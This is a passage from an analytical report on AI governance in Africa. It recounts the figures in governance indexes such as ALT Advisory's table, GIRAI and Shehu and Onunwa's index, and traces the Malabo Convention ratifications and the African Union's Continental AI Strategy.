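Sector regulators know their industries better. A central bank already examines banks and can threaten their licences, so Nigeria's requirement for yearly independent checks on AI models that detect money laundering fits easily into existing supervision. A hiring filter used by a furniture maker has no obvious supervisor. A digital lender may fall under the central bank, the data protection commission and the consumer protection commission, and each could assume that another is checking the lender's model. Nigeria's human rights commission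 has also set up a unit to deal with technology companies over AI-related harms.

A workable division of responsibility would leave each regulator in charge of its own sector, make the data protection authority responsible for personal data elsewhere, and have one body keep a list of who covers what. The list would show which systems nobody oversees, and those gaps are the strongest practical argument for creating a new AI regulator. A research institute could lend its engineers to all of these bodies.

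### What a "yes" meant in 2022

ALT Advisory recorded an expert body in about a quarter of African countries. This showed that those governments had asked identifiable people to think about AI, and it let journalists and campaigners know whom to ask.

The "yes" could not show whether those people could inspect a system or were still meeting. Kenya got a "yes", but journalists still had to go to the Ombudsman to learn how the health insurer's model worked. A "no" can also miss a working regulator, as Togo's would today.

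An assessor can avoid both errors by replacing the "yes" with a short entry for each country that identifies the body with the strongest power over AI systems, whatever its name, describes that power, and gives the date the body last used it. For Nigeria, that body would probably be the data protection commission or NITDA, and the National Centre for AI and Robotics would not appear.

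## How to combine the answers into a count, a score or a ranking

People who have a country's answers to the six questions usually want to compare it with its neighbours. A count adds up the "yes" answers, a score gives points for each answer, and a ranking orders countries by count or score. All three are easier to quote than the answers but harder to check, and careful researchers can rank the same countries very differently.

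### Recounting the 2022 table

ALT Advisory printed all 55 rows of its 2022 table, so anyone can recount the answers. The summary of findings gives 13 countries with an expert body on AI, but the rows show 14: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Sierra Leone, South Africa, Tunisia and Uganda. The overall total also supports 14, because the researchers confirmed 55 initiatives and the other questions account for 41 "yes" answers (30 for rights over automated decisions, four for strategies, one for a draft policy and six for development plans).

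This mistake is harmless, because both 13 and 14 are about a quarter of 55. One chart has a more serious mistake. Its labels for expert bodies are 7% "yes" and 91% "no", which are the correct shares for strategies, so someone probably reused the strategy chart without changing the labels. A reader who relied on the chart would think only four countries had an expert body.

ALT Advisory writes that 55% of countries had a data protection law with some right over automated decisions, 35% had no data protection law in force, and 14% had a law without such a right. These add up to 104%, which is too much for rounding to explain. The 55% and 35% are probably shares of all 55 countries, which gives 30 and 19 countries. The 14% is probably a share of only the 36 countries with a law, which gives five. These counts add up to 54, and the remaining country is The Gambia, which the table marks "partial".

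The same arithmetic suggests which five countries these were. If 19 of the table's 22 "no" answers on this question are for countries without any law, only three countries had a law that left out the right. The other two would be Egypt and Equatorial Guinea, which the table marks "unknown", so the text seems to count both as "no".

The study also happened to find 55 initiatives in 55 countries, so "30 out of 55" is both the share of initiatives that were about data protection and the share of countries that had the right. If someone updated the table today, the two shares would differ, and it would be easy to quote the wrong one.

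An assessor can check any table of this kind by recounting each column, adding up the parts and working out what each percentage is a percentage of. This takes perhaps 15 minutes for 55 countries and six questions. Nobody can check an index this way if it publishes only final scores, so such an index deserves less trust.

### What happens when the answers are added up

Mauritius and Morocco had the most "yes" answers in 2022, with four each, followed by Algeria, Sierra Leone and Tunisia with three. Eighteen countries had "no" on every question. The ranking depends on how much the seven "partial" answers count. Uganda had two "yes" answers and two "partial" ones, so if each "partial" is worth half a point, Uganda ties with Sierra Leone.

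The weight of each question matters even more, because it can change the ranking when the answers stay the same. In 2022 Sierra Leone had three "yes" answers, none of them about binding law. South Africa had two, one of them for the binding right on automated decisions in its data protection act. If every "yes" is worth one point, Sierra Leone leads by three to two. If a binding right is worth two points, the countries are level, and if it is worth three, South Africa leads by four to three.

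The right weight for each answer depends on who is using the ranking. A company deciding where to set up a research laboratory may reasonably care more about whether a country has a strategy and a development plan, while someone refused a loan by a machine needs a legal right covering automated decisions. A ranking for general use should therefore publish its weights and, ideally, show whether the order changes under different ones.

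### What governments reported about themselves

An assessor can also ask governments directly, as UNESCO did in its survey. The results differed from ALT Advisory's findings on more than strategies.

| Subject | UNESCO: yes, out of 32 governments | ALT Advisory: yes, out of 55 countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | 13 | 4 |
| AI as a priority in the development plan | 21 | 6, plus 4 partial |
| Legislation | 6, on "some of the challenges of AI" | 0, plus 1 partial |

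UNESCO counted 13 countries with an AI strategy in its survey, more than three times ALT Advisory's total. Governments can't have adopted the extra strategies between the two counts, because UNESCO's came first. Missing countries can't explain the gap either, because UNESCO's count would still be 13 even if none of the 23 countries it has no answers for had a strategy.

Unpublished documents may explain part of the gap on strategies, but they don't explain the gap on development plans well, because governments normally publish those plans. For development plans, the two sources most likely used different definitions of "priority". A ministry official may remember a paragraph on AI and answer "yes", while an outside researcher looks for AI among the plan's main goals. The question about legislation was also broader, since a data protection act could count as a law that addresses some of AI's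 challenges.

An assessor who only checks documents will miss things that officials know but haven't published, such as whether a strategy has a budget or a task force still meets. But officials answering a survey may report what they would like to be true. The practical solution is to use a survey for leads and then ask for the document. If a government says it has a strategy but won't show it to anyone, the assessor can record "reported, not confirmed", which is more useful than either a "yes" or a "no".

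### A score out of 24

In their 2025 index, Shehu and Onunwa tried to measure how far 20 African governments had moved from writing strategies to carrying them out. The index has 12 criteria in four groups and a maximum of 24 points, which works out at two per criterion.

The policy design group covers whether a country has a finished strategy, how specific it is, and whether an institution is in charge of it. Implementation capacity covers the budget, public participation and whether projects are under way. Governance and accountability covers legal frameworks, ethics and monitoring. External engagement covers regional and international cooperation, and foreign investment in AI.

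Egypt and Ethiopia came first with 20 points each, and Kenya and Mauritius had 19. Shehu and Onunwa credit Egypt with a detailed strategy, a national council to oversee it, and performance indicators for one, three and five years ahead, but note that the strategy has no clear budget. Ethiopia's federal budget of July 2025 gave the Ethiopian AI Institute 1.13 billion birr (about $7.7 million), 42% more than the year before, but the country's policy has no clear indicators. Neither country had a binding AI law.

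Countries could lead the ranking without a legal framework because having one is worth only two points, the same as foreign investment. A country could score zero on law, ethics and monitoring and still total 18, one point less than Kenya. The investments listed for Ethiopia include a planned $250 million centre for bitcoin mining and AI, which may be good for the economy but doesn't help anyone challenge a decision.

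Kenya's score also depends on how one interprets its budget. Shehu and Onunwa describe KSh 152 billion (about $1.1 billion) as money the government has committed until 2030, mostly for infrastructure. The Global Center's review of the same strategy found it unclear how Kenya would attract the funding it needed. If the money is mostly planned rather than committed, Kenya should lose a point or two, enough to move it down the table. A one-point gap between countries reflects a single judgement on one criterion, so it is safer to treat the top four as a group.

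Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* (2026), a brief from an American think tank, describes two of these leaders, Kenya and Ethiopia, in nearly opposite terms, as case studies of the harm weak institutions do. The two descriptions are compatible if "strong" means funded and close to power in one and able to restrain the government in the other. Ethiopia's AI Institute answers to the prime minister and has a growing budget, so it is strong in the first sense only.

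### A score out of 100

The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI), which the Global Center on AI Governance first published in 2024, is based on human rights rather than delivery. According to the press release for the 2026 edition, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the center's researchers turned international commitments such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics into indicators they could compare across countries. They then hired one local expert in each of 135 countries, 39 of them African, to collect evidence.

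The indicators cover three kinds of evidence, or pillars. The first is AI policy, which includes laws, regulations and policies, as well as whether anyone is carrying them out. The other two are the work of civil society and the conditions that make responsible AI easier to achieve. The indicators are also grouped into five subjects, or dimensions: AI in public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, and trust and safety.

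The 2026 Global Responsible AI Index appears to give its five dimensions equal weight. 360 Mozambique's *Nigeria Tops Africa in 2026 Global Responsible AI Index* lists Nigeria's scores as 63.45 for trust and safety, 52.06 for inclusion and diversity, 49.63 for ethics and sustainability, 40.85 for labour and skills and 23.65 for AI in public services. Their simple average is 45.93, the same as Nigeria's overall score. So a good result on trust and safety can make up for a bad one on public services. The public services score is probably the most relevant one for a Nigerian whom an automated system has wrongly refused a welfare payment.

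| | State of AI Policy in Africa 2025 | GIRAI 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| African countries | 20 | 39 |
| Evidence | As of October 2025 | November 2023 to September 2025 |
| Scale | 24 points over 12 criteria | 0 to 100, the average of five dimensions |
| Leaders | Egypt and Ethiopia (20), Kenya and Mauritius (19) | Nigeria (45.93), Egypt (41.26), Kenya (39.53), Ghana (38.43), Benin (37.01) |

Egypt and Kenya do well in both indexes. Nigeria leads GIRAI but not Shehu and Onunwa's index, where it loses marks because its AI policy has no dedicated funding and no statute behind it. In GIRAI, Nigeria gets credit for broader laws that also apply to AI. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress*, the GIRAI report lists Nigeria's data protection act and the 2025 directive under it as strengths, especially for protecting children, along with programmes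 to teach people about AI.

Ethiopia has the reverse pattern. It shares first place in Shehu and Onunwa's index but is not among the six African countries that scored above GIRAI's global average of about 35 (the five in the table and Morocco). Shehu and Onunwa give points for a large budget and foreign data centres, while GIRAI's dimensions are mostly about what happens to people. The choice between the two indexes depends on whether the reader wants to know which governments are getting things done or which have rules and programmes that protect rights.

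A country can rank high in GIRAI and still have harmful uses of AI. The Global Center on AI Governance reports documented cases of AI with unacceptable risks in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda, two of which are in the African top five. The evidence period also ended in September 2025, so the scores leave out everything African governments did in 2026, including Ghana's launch of its strategy and the Kenyan data protection authority's guidance on AI.

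News reports of the ranking contain errors that contradict the index's own list. 360 Mozambique reports that South Africa came second in Africa with 29.68 points, but at least seven other African countries scored higher. Camara, in *Indice mondial sur l'IA responsable*, gives Côte d'Ivoire 39.33, which would place it ahead of Ghana. That figure is probably a misprint, because Côte d'Ivoire isn't among the six countries above the global average and so must have scored below about 35.

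### Whether 21% or 5% of the rules are binding

Africa's average in GIRAI was 22, the lowest of any region. In the 39 countries, the Global Center on AI Governance found 170 cases of a framework covering one of the index's policy areas, a little over four per country. Only 21% of these, about 36, were legally enforceable. The rest were mostly strategies, guidance and draft policies.

Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) gives a much lower number from the same index. It reports that fully binding rules cover 4.68% of the African indicators and that 79.5% have no framework.

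These percentages are consistent because they have different denominators. In a grid with a row for each of the 39 countries and a column for each policy area, the 4.68% is a share of all the cells, while the 21% is a share of only the cells that contain a framework. If 79.5% of the cells are empty, 20.5% are filled, and 21% of 20.5% is 4.3%, which is close to 4.68%.

That is close to 4.68% but not equal. If the 170 cases are 20.5% of the grid, the grid has about 830 cells. Binding cases then number about 36 if they are 21% of the 170 cases, and about 39 if they are 4.68% of the grid, so the two sources differ by roughly three cases. They may have treated a few partly binding frameworks differently, or one may have left out an indicator. Counting the cases in the index's country-level data should settle the difference, and is worth doing before quoting either percentage.

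The 21% is the share of African governments' rules touching on AI that are enforceable. The 4.68% is the share of all the areas assessed that enforceable rules cover. A campaigner who wants the situation to look bad will prefer the smaller number, and a ministry will prefer the larger one. Both are correct if reported with their denominators. Neither is a count of AI laws, because the binding rule can come from a data protection act.

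### How much of Nigeria's rise is real

Nigeria ranked 80th in the first edition of GIRAI, with a score of 7.21, and later rose 42 places to 38th. *Nigeria Ranks First In Africa On Latest Global AI Index* (Odoh, 2026) quotes the communications ministry as saying that the rise "reflects deliberate and strategic efforts by the federal government". The ministry had an obvious interest in crediting the government, and the Global Center had also changed the index between the two rankings.

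*Índice Global sobre IA Responsable* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), the Spanish version of the first report, describes the original method. Researchers in 138 countries answered 98 questions on each of 19 subjects, or 1,862 in all. Each subject received a score from 0 to 100 for government frameworks, for government actions and for the work of non-state groups. The team averaged these scores, then adjusted them with a coefficient that reflected how effective the government was and how freely non-state groups could work. It then weighted the three results and added them.

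The second edition has five dimensions instead of three, different pillars and more emphasis on implementation. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) confirms that the organisation updated the measurement framework after consulting regional experts, and revised how it collected data.

Changes like these can raise a country's score even if nothing in the country has changed. To take invented numbers, suppose a country's policies earn 30 points, which are multiplied by a coefficient of 0.5 because its institutions are weak, leaving 15. A new method then drops the coefficient and makes institutional conditions a separate part of the score, worth 20%. If the country gets 50 for conditions, its total is 80% of 30 plus 20% of 50, which is 34. Its score has more than doubled even though it has adopted no new policies. The second edition's "enabling conditions" pillar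 may or may not work like this, but the example shows why Nigeria's higher score doesn't necessarily mean that its AI governance is six times better than in 2024.

A change of scale affects ranks less than scores, because it applies to every country. Ranks still depend on the weights, and countries in the middle of the 2026 table have similar scores. Fewer than 15 points separate Nigeria in 38th place from Senegal in 74th, so a difference of four points corresponds to about ten places. A change in the weights that happened to favour Nigeria's strengths could easily move it up that far.

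Some of the credit may also be for an older law. Nigeria's data protection act became law in June 2023, before the first edition's evidence period ended in November 2023. If the researchers gave the act little weight in 2024 and a lot in 2026, that part of the change in Nigeria's score comes from how they scored the act rather than from new progress in the country.

Even so, part of Nigeria's rise is almost certainly real. Its AI strategy, its central bank's AI standards and its data protection directive all date from 2025, before the evidence period closed. According to the Global Center on AI Governance, the average country in the Global South also went from having frameworks on 2.5 of the index's topics to 4.7, so Nigeria had to do more than most of these countries to overtake so many.

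To separate the effect of the new method from changes in the evidence, the Global Center would have to score the 2024 evidence with the 2026 method, or the 2026 evidence with the 2024 method, and publish both results. Until then, it is safest to say only that Nigeria ranked first in Africa in the 2026 edition, and to leave its 42-place rise off any chart of progress.

### Readiness indices and their African critics

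The Government AI Readiness Index, by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, measures how well prepared governments are to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition has 69 indicators in six groups. Only one group covers governance, and the others include infrastructure and public sector adoption. Telegraph.ng's *Nigeria ranks 72nd globally in 2025 government AI readiness index* lists Kenya (65th), South Africa (67th), Mauritius (71st) and Nigeria (72nd) as the leaders in Sub-Saharan Africa.

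A government can be ready to use AI without being ready to control it. Better computing infrastructure would raise a country's readiness score, but it might also let the country's health insurer introduce a faulty model sooner. Nigeria climbed 31 places in the Oxford Insights readiness index, but Oxford Insights had also introduced a new method, which may account for some of the rise.

UNESCO's readiness assessments describe matters such as law, skills and infrastructure in each country. They don't rank countries, but they are easily confused with an index. *Nigeria Ranks Best in Africa for AI Governance* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the Nigerian government announced its first place in Africa at the launch of its UNESCO assessment in June, so guests could have thought that UNESCO had awarded it. The Global Center on AI Governance, which publishes GIRAI, also led UNESCO assessments in nine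 countries and has advised on national AI policies. This experience probably makes its researchers better informed, but the Center may also be scoring policies it helped to shape, and it should disclose which ones.

African organisations complain more broadly that global measures miss much of what matters on the continent. Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap* argues that high-income economies built the older indices for themselves and often treated Africa as a gap in the data. In Graphic Online's *New AI governance platform seeks to map Africa’s digital future*, the foundation behind a new African AI policy tracker likewise says that global benchmarks lack depth on Africa.

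The Lawyers Hub launched its own Africa AI Governance Index in July 2026. Its 97 researchers worked in their home countries and scored 54 states on 80 indicators. They asked, for instance, whether national strategies protect the African workers who label data and moderate content for AI companies abroad, and found no strategy that explicitly did. A global index could easily leave out this question, since few rich countries have such an industry on the same scale.

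Assessments made with local knowledge still have problems of definition and weighting. The Lawyers Hub counts about 15 states with a formal AI framework, while the OECD lists 17 with a strategy. Someone also had to choose the weights for the Hub's eight groups of indicators. But the Hub says each observation links to its evidence, so a reader who disagrees with a score can look up the reason for it.

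### Kenya in 2022 and in 2026

For example, an assessor could ask ALT Advisory's six questions about Kenya again after four years. The answers for December 2026 follow the strict rule for AI laws, which counts only statutes in force.

| Question | June 2022 | December 2026 | Evidence for the later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI law | No | No | A bill in the Senate, with the responsible committee against it |
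| Rights over automated decisions | Yes | Yes | Section 35 of the 2019 data protection act, as before |
| AI strategy | No | Yes | The 2025–2030 strategy |
| Draft AI policy | No | Yes | The draft AI and Emerging Technologies Policy, open for comment in July 2026 |
| Expert body | Yes | Yes | A past task force, and newer working groups |
| Priority in the development plan | No | Not yet settled | Depends on the contents of the 2023–2027 plan |

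The answer on expert bodies needs some explanation because ALT Advisory asks whether a country "has established" one. Kenya will therefore always get a "yes" for the task force on blockchain and AI it appointed in 2018, even though the task force finished its work long ago. Shehu and Onunwa also mention working groups in commerce and the media that support the ICT ministry, though these may not be government bodies.

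Kenya's count therefore rises from two to four, and could reach five if the plan makes AI a priority. A lenient assessor would add a "partial" for the bill. On a chart, the increase would look like one of the fastest improvements in Africa.

Both new "yes" answers are for documents that create no legal duties. On the two questions about binding law, Kenya still has one "yes", for the same section of the same act as in 2022. A household that the Social Health Authority overcharges because of a faulty prediction has the same right over automated decisions as it would have had four years ago.

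Some things have improved for that household, but the six questions don't record them. The data protection authority has issued its guidance on AI, and some Safaricom subscribers have won their case over leaked data. If people are more likely to win a case under the 2019 act than they were in 2022, they are better protected, even though the answers haven't changed.

A fairer summary would count binding protections separately from plans and bodies. In June 2022 Kenya had one of two binding protections and one of four plans or bodies. In December 2026 it has one of the two protections and at least three of the four plans or bodies. This summary is only a few words longer than a single total, and it shows that the growth has been in plans and bodies.

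It would also stop Kenya's total from falling if the country adopts its draft policy in 2027. Otherwise, Kenya would lose its "yes" for having a draft and gain no new one, because it already has a "yes" for its strategy. Its total would drop from four to three, even though the government would have finished the document that the Senate committee wanted to see before any AI law.

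## Why the African Union's rules took so long and bind so little

A common set of binding African rules would spare smaller governments the work of writing their own, and would give a household in Kenya and a farmer in Togo the same protections. The African Union has two texts that could have served this purpose. The Malabo Convention of 2014 is a binding treaty, but about two thirds of the Union's members have not ratified it, and the governments that negotiated it were not thinking of AI. The Continental AI Strategy of 2024 is about AI and covers all 55 members, but it is not binding.

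### Two timelines

The African Union's AI strategy began in 2019, when African ministers responsible for ICT met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, and asked member states to set up a working group on AI. According to the Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the group was to study a common African stance, a training framework for the continent and a think tank to assess joint projects. It first met in February 2021, with Egypt as chair, and its stated mission was to produce a single African strategy. Yilma and Wodajo found little further news of it until May 2022, when the Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, and an expert panel on emerging technologies were reported to be overseeing the drafting of a strategy. It was unclear whether this was the same project or a separate one.

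Work on the strategy sped up once the Union's secretariat, the African Union Commission, was responsible for it. In November 2023 the ministers approved a conceptual framework. The Executive Council then told the Commission to work faster, the Commission held online consultations in April 2024, and the Council endorsed the strategy in Accra that July. The pandemic probably explains part of the slow start, but the ministers had also addressed their original request to 55 governments, so no single office was responsible for delivering anything.

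The Malabo Convention also took about five years from the first declaration to adoption. Diplo's *The Malabo Convention* (2024) traces it to a declaration of 2009, followed by a first draft in 2011, two years of consultations and, in 2013, an online petition against it. The Union's Assembly adopted the convention on 27 June 2014.

The treaty then needed 15 ratifications to take effect. Senegal ratified first, in August 2016. Niger was 13th, in March 2022, and more than a year passed before the next country ratified. Mauritania was 15th, on 9 May 2023, and the treaty entered into force 30 days later, almost nine years after its adoption.

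### How a treaty comes to bind a country

Signing a treaty like Malabo shows that a government supports it, but the country is not bound by its rules until it ratifies the treaty and deposits a formal document with the chair of the African Union Commission. SOAWR's *Protocol Watch*, a guide to an earlier African Union treaty on women's rights, explains that each country's law determines whether the executive or parliament ratifies, and how. Where parliament has to approve, the treaty competes for time with budgets, elections and domestic bills, and the Union cannot put it on the agenda.

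In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the president called for ratification of the Malabo Convention in October 2022, and the Council of Ministers adopted a bill to authorise it on 6 December, according to Data Protection Africa's *Democratic Republic of Congo*. Kandolo (2025), in *La ratification par la RDC de la Convention de Malabo*, reports that an ordinance with the force of law authorised ratification in March 2023 and that the National Assembly approved it on 4 April. But the government did not deposit the ratification document with the African Union until 27 June 2025. On these dates, the domestic approvals took about four months and the deposit took more than two years, so parliament was not the main cause of delay.

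Other countries have been held up at other stages. In Madagascar, both chambers passed the ratification law in June 2024 and the constitutional court cleared it in July, but DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Madagascar* still listed its publication in the official gazette as pending. Cape Verde ratified in November 2020 but took almost 15 months to deposit the document.

Kenya's cabinet approved the Malabo Convention in 2025, but the National Assembly had not by September 2026, according to Naliaka (2026), in *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya*. One reason for the delay is a belief that Kenya's own laws are more modern than the treaty. This is correct for automated decisions, because Kenya's data protection act lets people ask for a new decision that is not solely automated, and the treaty does not. However, according to a policy brief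 for Mzalendo Trust and Oxfam Kenya, a country that has ratified the treaty can propose amendments to fix its weaknesses.

African Union treaties can be ratified faster than Malabo was. The African Union's official register, *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters*, shows that the African Continental Free Trade Area agreement took effect 14 months after its adoption in 2018. A charter on local government that the Assembly adopted on the same day as Malabo took effect after about four and a half years, half the time Malabo took.

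Governments probably took so long because they gained little by hurrying. A country can pass a data protection act alone, whereas free trade with its neighbours requires an agreement. Kimumwe, writing for the African digital rights organisation CIPESA, counts 40 countries with data protection laws and only 16 that have ratified the Malabo Convention, so many countries passed their own law without ratifying the treaty. Yilma and Wodajo add that governments modelled these laws directly on European texts, which reduced the need for the African treaty.

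### Whether 16 or 19 countries have ratified

The best count for December 2026 is 19 reported ratifications, 16 of which are confirmed by an official list dated 8 July 2024 (African Union, 2024). The list also shows 13 countries that had signed but not ratified, including Benin, which signed in January 2015. Tech Hive Advisory's update for March and April 2026 reported three more ratifications, by the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Madagascar and Lesotho. In June 2025, Kandolo had already called the DRC the 19th state to ratify, which is consistent with this count if Madagascar and Lesotho ratified first.

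Some later sources give lower figures. Kimumwe gave a total of 16 in about mid-2026. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) put the share at less than a third in October 2025, or at most 18 countries. These writers may have relied on the 2024 list, or the three new countries may not all have completed the last step.

The African Union's register does not settle the matter. In June 2026 the Union updated its entries for several treaties, but the entry for the Malabo Convention still gave no date of entry into force and showed May 2020 as its last update. Confirming the total of 19 would require a newer status list with three more deposit dates.

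Whichever total is right, it excludes most of the continent's largest countries. As of July 2024, Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya and Morocco had not signed the treaty, and Nigeria and South Africa had signed but not ratified it. When the treaty took effect, EU Cyber Direct's *Africa’s cybersecurity treaty enters into force* asked whether it could work for the whole region without such countries. For now, the treaty gives little help to someone in Togo with a complaint against a lender in Nairobi or Lagos, because Kenya and Nigeria have accepted no duties under it.

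Even after ratification, the treaty's effect depends on what the government does next. Kandolo explains that the Congolese constitution places published treaties above ordinary laws, and argues that Malabo's provisions apply directly. A Congolese borrower could therefore try to rely on the treaty's rule about automated decisions. But Kandolo also writes that the treaty's main purpose is to make states pass laws and set up authorities, rather than to give people rights they can invoke themselves. A court would have to decide which view applies to a particular article.

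The treaty also requires an independent data protection authority. In August 2024 a Congolese minister gave this job to the telecoms regulator, and Kandolo doubts that the arrangement meets the treaty's standard. So the Congo may have accepted a duty in 2025 that it was already failing to meet. Kandolo still considers ratification a step forward, because the treaty's general principles apply to AI as to any other technology, and member states could add a protocol on AI later.

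### What the Continental AI Strategy asks of governments

The strategy has fifteen action areas, and the first is governance. It divides this work into five activities.

| Activity | What a government would do |
|---|---|
| Use existing laws | Enforce laws on data protection, consumer protection, competition and similar subjects, and amend them to cover harm from AI |
| Find the gaps | Look for problems those laws miss, such as protection for gig workers, public purchasing of AI and AI used as a medical device |
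| Adopt a policy framework | Write a national AI strategy after open public consultation |
| Assess AI systems | Set up impact assessments and independent review, and consult the communities affected |
| Keep researching | Support African-led studies of new risks and of whether the rules work |

A dedicated AI act is not one of the five, although a government might decide it needs one to close the gaps. Starting with existing laws is sensible for countries with small budgets, and the OECD gives similar advice.

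The strategy also recommends that each country keep a public register of the AI systems in use there, showing whom they may affect, what has gone wrong and how to complain. If Kenya had kept such a register for its health insurer's income model, journalists might not have needed the Ombudsman's help to learn how the model worked. The strategy also recommends independent national institutions to oversee AI and offer redress to people it harms.

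All of this is voluntary. The strategy gives member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying it out through their own AI strategies, but sets no penalty if they do nothing.

Its timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, 2025 and 2026, governments and the Union are to create governance frameworks and national strategies, raise money and train staff. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start in the second phase, in 2028. The timetable sets no deadlines for individual countries.

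Monitoring is also loose. The Union is to develop an African AI readiness index and a website showing progress, while governments evaluate their own strategies, including budgets and targets. The continental strategy mentions regular progress reports only as part of a communication plan and does not make clear who must report to whom. Judged by the same checklist as a national strategy, it has a timetable but no set budget, and its implementation chapter has no measurable targets, such as a share of countries with a working regulator by 2030.

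### What the African Union had done by December 2026

The first phase is ending, so an assessor can begin to compare the strategy's promises with the results.

| Promise | When due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National AI strategies | 2025–2026 | About 17 of 55 countries |
| Continental advisory board on AI | 2025–2026 | Not confirmed |
| Five-year implementation plan | No date | Not confirmed |
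| Regional AI ethics board | No date | Not confirmed |
| African AI readiness index | No date | Not confirmed |
| Midterm review | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Core projects | From 2028 | Not yet due |

"Not confirmed" means an assessor still needs a document, such as a list of the advisory board's members or the text of the implementation plan. A good place to start is the African Union's *Decisions* (2026), which records what the Executive Council decided in Addis Ababa on 11 and 12 February, followed by the decisions of later sessions. The Africa AI Governance Index, which the Lawyers Hub launched in July 2026, would not count as the promised readiness index because an independent organisation produced it.

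The national strategies are the clearest result, but the Union deserves only part of the credit because, by the OECD's dates, governments had adopted most of them before the first phase began. The confirmed follow-up at continental level consists mostly of more documents, including the AI roadmap that AUDA-NEPAD released in February 2025 to complement the strategy. Yilma and Wodajo note that the roadmap's governance advice consists only of high-level recommendations.

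### Whether the Union wrote the strategy for the UN

Yilma and Wodajo argue that the strategy requires so little of governments because its main purpose was to support Africa's position in the UN negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024. If they are right, governing AI in Africa was at most a secondary aim, and it would be unsurprising if governments treated the strategy lightly.

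Their best evidence is a speech by Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the African Union Commission, at the Accra session that endorsed the strategy. He told ministers that the strategy and a companion text, the African Digital Compact, would serve as "advocacy instruments in favour of the African Common Position" in the UN talks. The forewords to the Compact express the same aim.

The timing also fits. The UN released its first draft in April 2024, the same month the African Union Commission held online consultations, and the Executive Council endorsed the strategy two months before the UN summit. Yilma and Wodajo describe the process as rushed and opaque, and believe the text was largely produced between April and July.

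They also cite the Executive Council's decision, which asked member states to support the implementation of both African texts, have their diplomats at the UN promote the African Digital Compact's recommendations in the Global Digital Compact negotiations, and take part in global talks on AI while promoting the AI strategy. This evidence is mixed, because the first request is about implementation and the second mentions the African Digital Compact but not the AI strategy.

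The strategy contains more evidence against the claim, some of which Yilma and Wodajo acknowledge. In the foreword, Amani Abou-Zeid, the commissioner who oversaw it, urges countries to speed up its "domestication", or national adoption, and does not mention the UN talks. The proposals for an ethics board, an advisory board and a review in 2027 would have been little use to diplomats whose negotiations ended in September 2024. Participation in global AI governance is only one of the strategy's fifteen action areas. The project also began in 2019, and ministers had approved its framework five months before the UN's first draft appeared.

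The UN negotiations therefore probably explain why the Commission finished the strategy when it did, and perhaps why parts of it look hurried. For example, it cites a Canadian AI act and a British AI regulation as models, but Yilma and Wodajo point out that Canada had not enacted its bill and Britain had not formally introduced a regulation. Still, the evidence doesn't show that the strategy was written chiefly for the UN. A document written to meet a diplomatic deadline can also have a domestic purpose, and most of this one is about what African governments should do at home.

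If the African Union has a working advisory board and carries out a serious review in 2027, that would count against Yilma and Wodajo's claim. If it does neither, they may be right, or the Union may have lacked the money.

The strategy seems to have achieved little as a tool of advocacy. The Global Digital Compact's main results on AI were commitments to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and Yilma and Wodajo think the compact leaves hardly any room for a distinctly African position.

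### Other resolutions and declarations

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, a separate body from the African Union Commission, adopted Resolution 473 on AI in 2021, before the Continental AI Strategy existed. The resolution calls on states to make sure AI and robotics are compatible with the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. It also calls for states to keep AI under human control and for this requirement to become a recognised human rights principle. The resolution is only guidance, but the Charter is a binding treaty, in force since 1986. A lawyer challenging an AI system could therefore use the resolution to argue about what the Charter requires, which may make the resolution more useful in court than the strategy.

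The human rights commission also promised a study to develop standards for these technologies. Three years later, the strategy mentioned the promise but not a finished study. An assessor should look for a published study and check whether it proposes specific duties or only repeats the principles.

The African Union and almost all its members signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at a summit in 2025. Among other pledges, the declaration supports an African AI Scientific Panel of experts from the continent and the diaspora, which would give policymakers evidence on AI's risks and opportunities. Yilma and Wodajo see little new in this, because UN members had already agreed to create a similar global panel. A regional panel could still be useful if it studied systems that a global one might overlook, such as credit scoring from mobile money records, though it would only advise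 governments and would not regulate companies.

Two more texts, both political commitments, followed in 2026, as Tech Hive Advisory reported in its spring update. The African Union's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts, issued a communiqué affirming Africa's sovereign right to use AI for peace, security and development in accordance with international law. A science conference of the East African Community, a regional bloc that includes Kenya and Rwanda, adopted a declaration with 15 commitments on subjects such as governance, infrastructure and skills.

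A proposed African Charter on Trustworthy AI could go further, depending on its form. A charter can be a treaty, like the African human rights charter, or have no legal force, like Libya's 2026 AI ethics charter. If the new charter is a declaration, governments can adopt it quickly but will be free to ignore it. If it is a treaty, it will need ratifications before it takes effect. If heads of state adopted it in 2027, it would take effect in 2028 at the pace of the free trade agreement, or in 2036 at the pace of the Malabo Convention.

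## How to find what is holding a country back

Even a binding African charter would leave each government to write, pay for and enforce its own rules. Governments get stuck at different stages of this work, and help that works for one may be useless to another. An assessor should therefore find out at which stage a country is stuck before asking why.

### Five stages

A policy or law usually passes through five stages, though a government can skip the fourth by giving the work to an existing regulator.

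| Stage | Evidence that the country has finished it | Help that suits a country stuck there |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A complete text that the public can read | Experienced drafters, and someone to check the sources |
| Adoption | A cabinet decision, or a vote in parliament and a signature | Amendments that answer the objections |
| Funding | Amounts in the current national budget | A budget line that lasts several years |
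| Setting up a body | Named leaders, staff and legal powers | Appointments, or an existing regulator to take on the work |
| Enforcement | Inspections, orders, fines or published decisions | Specialists, and legal power to demand evidence |

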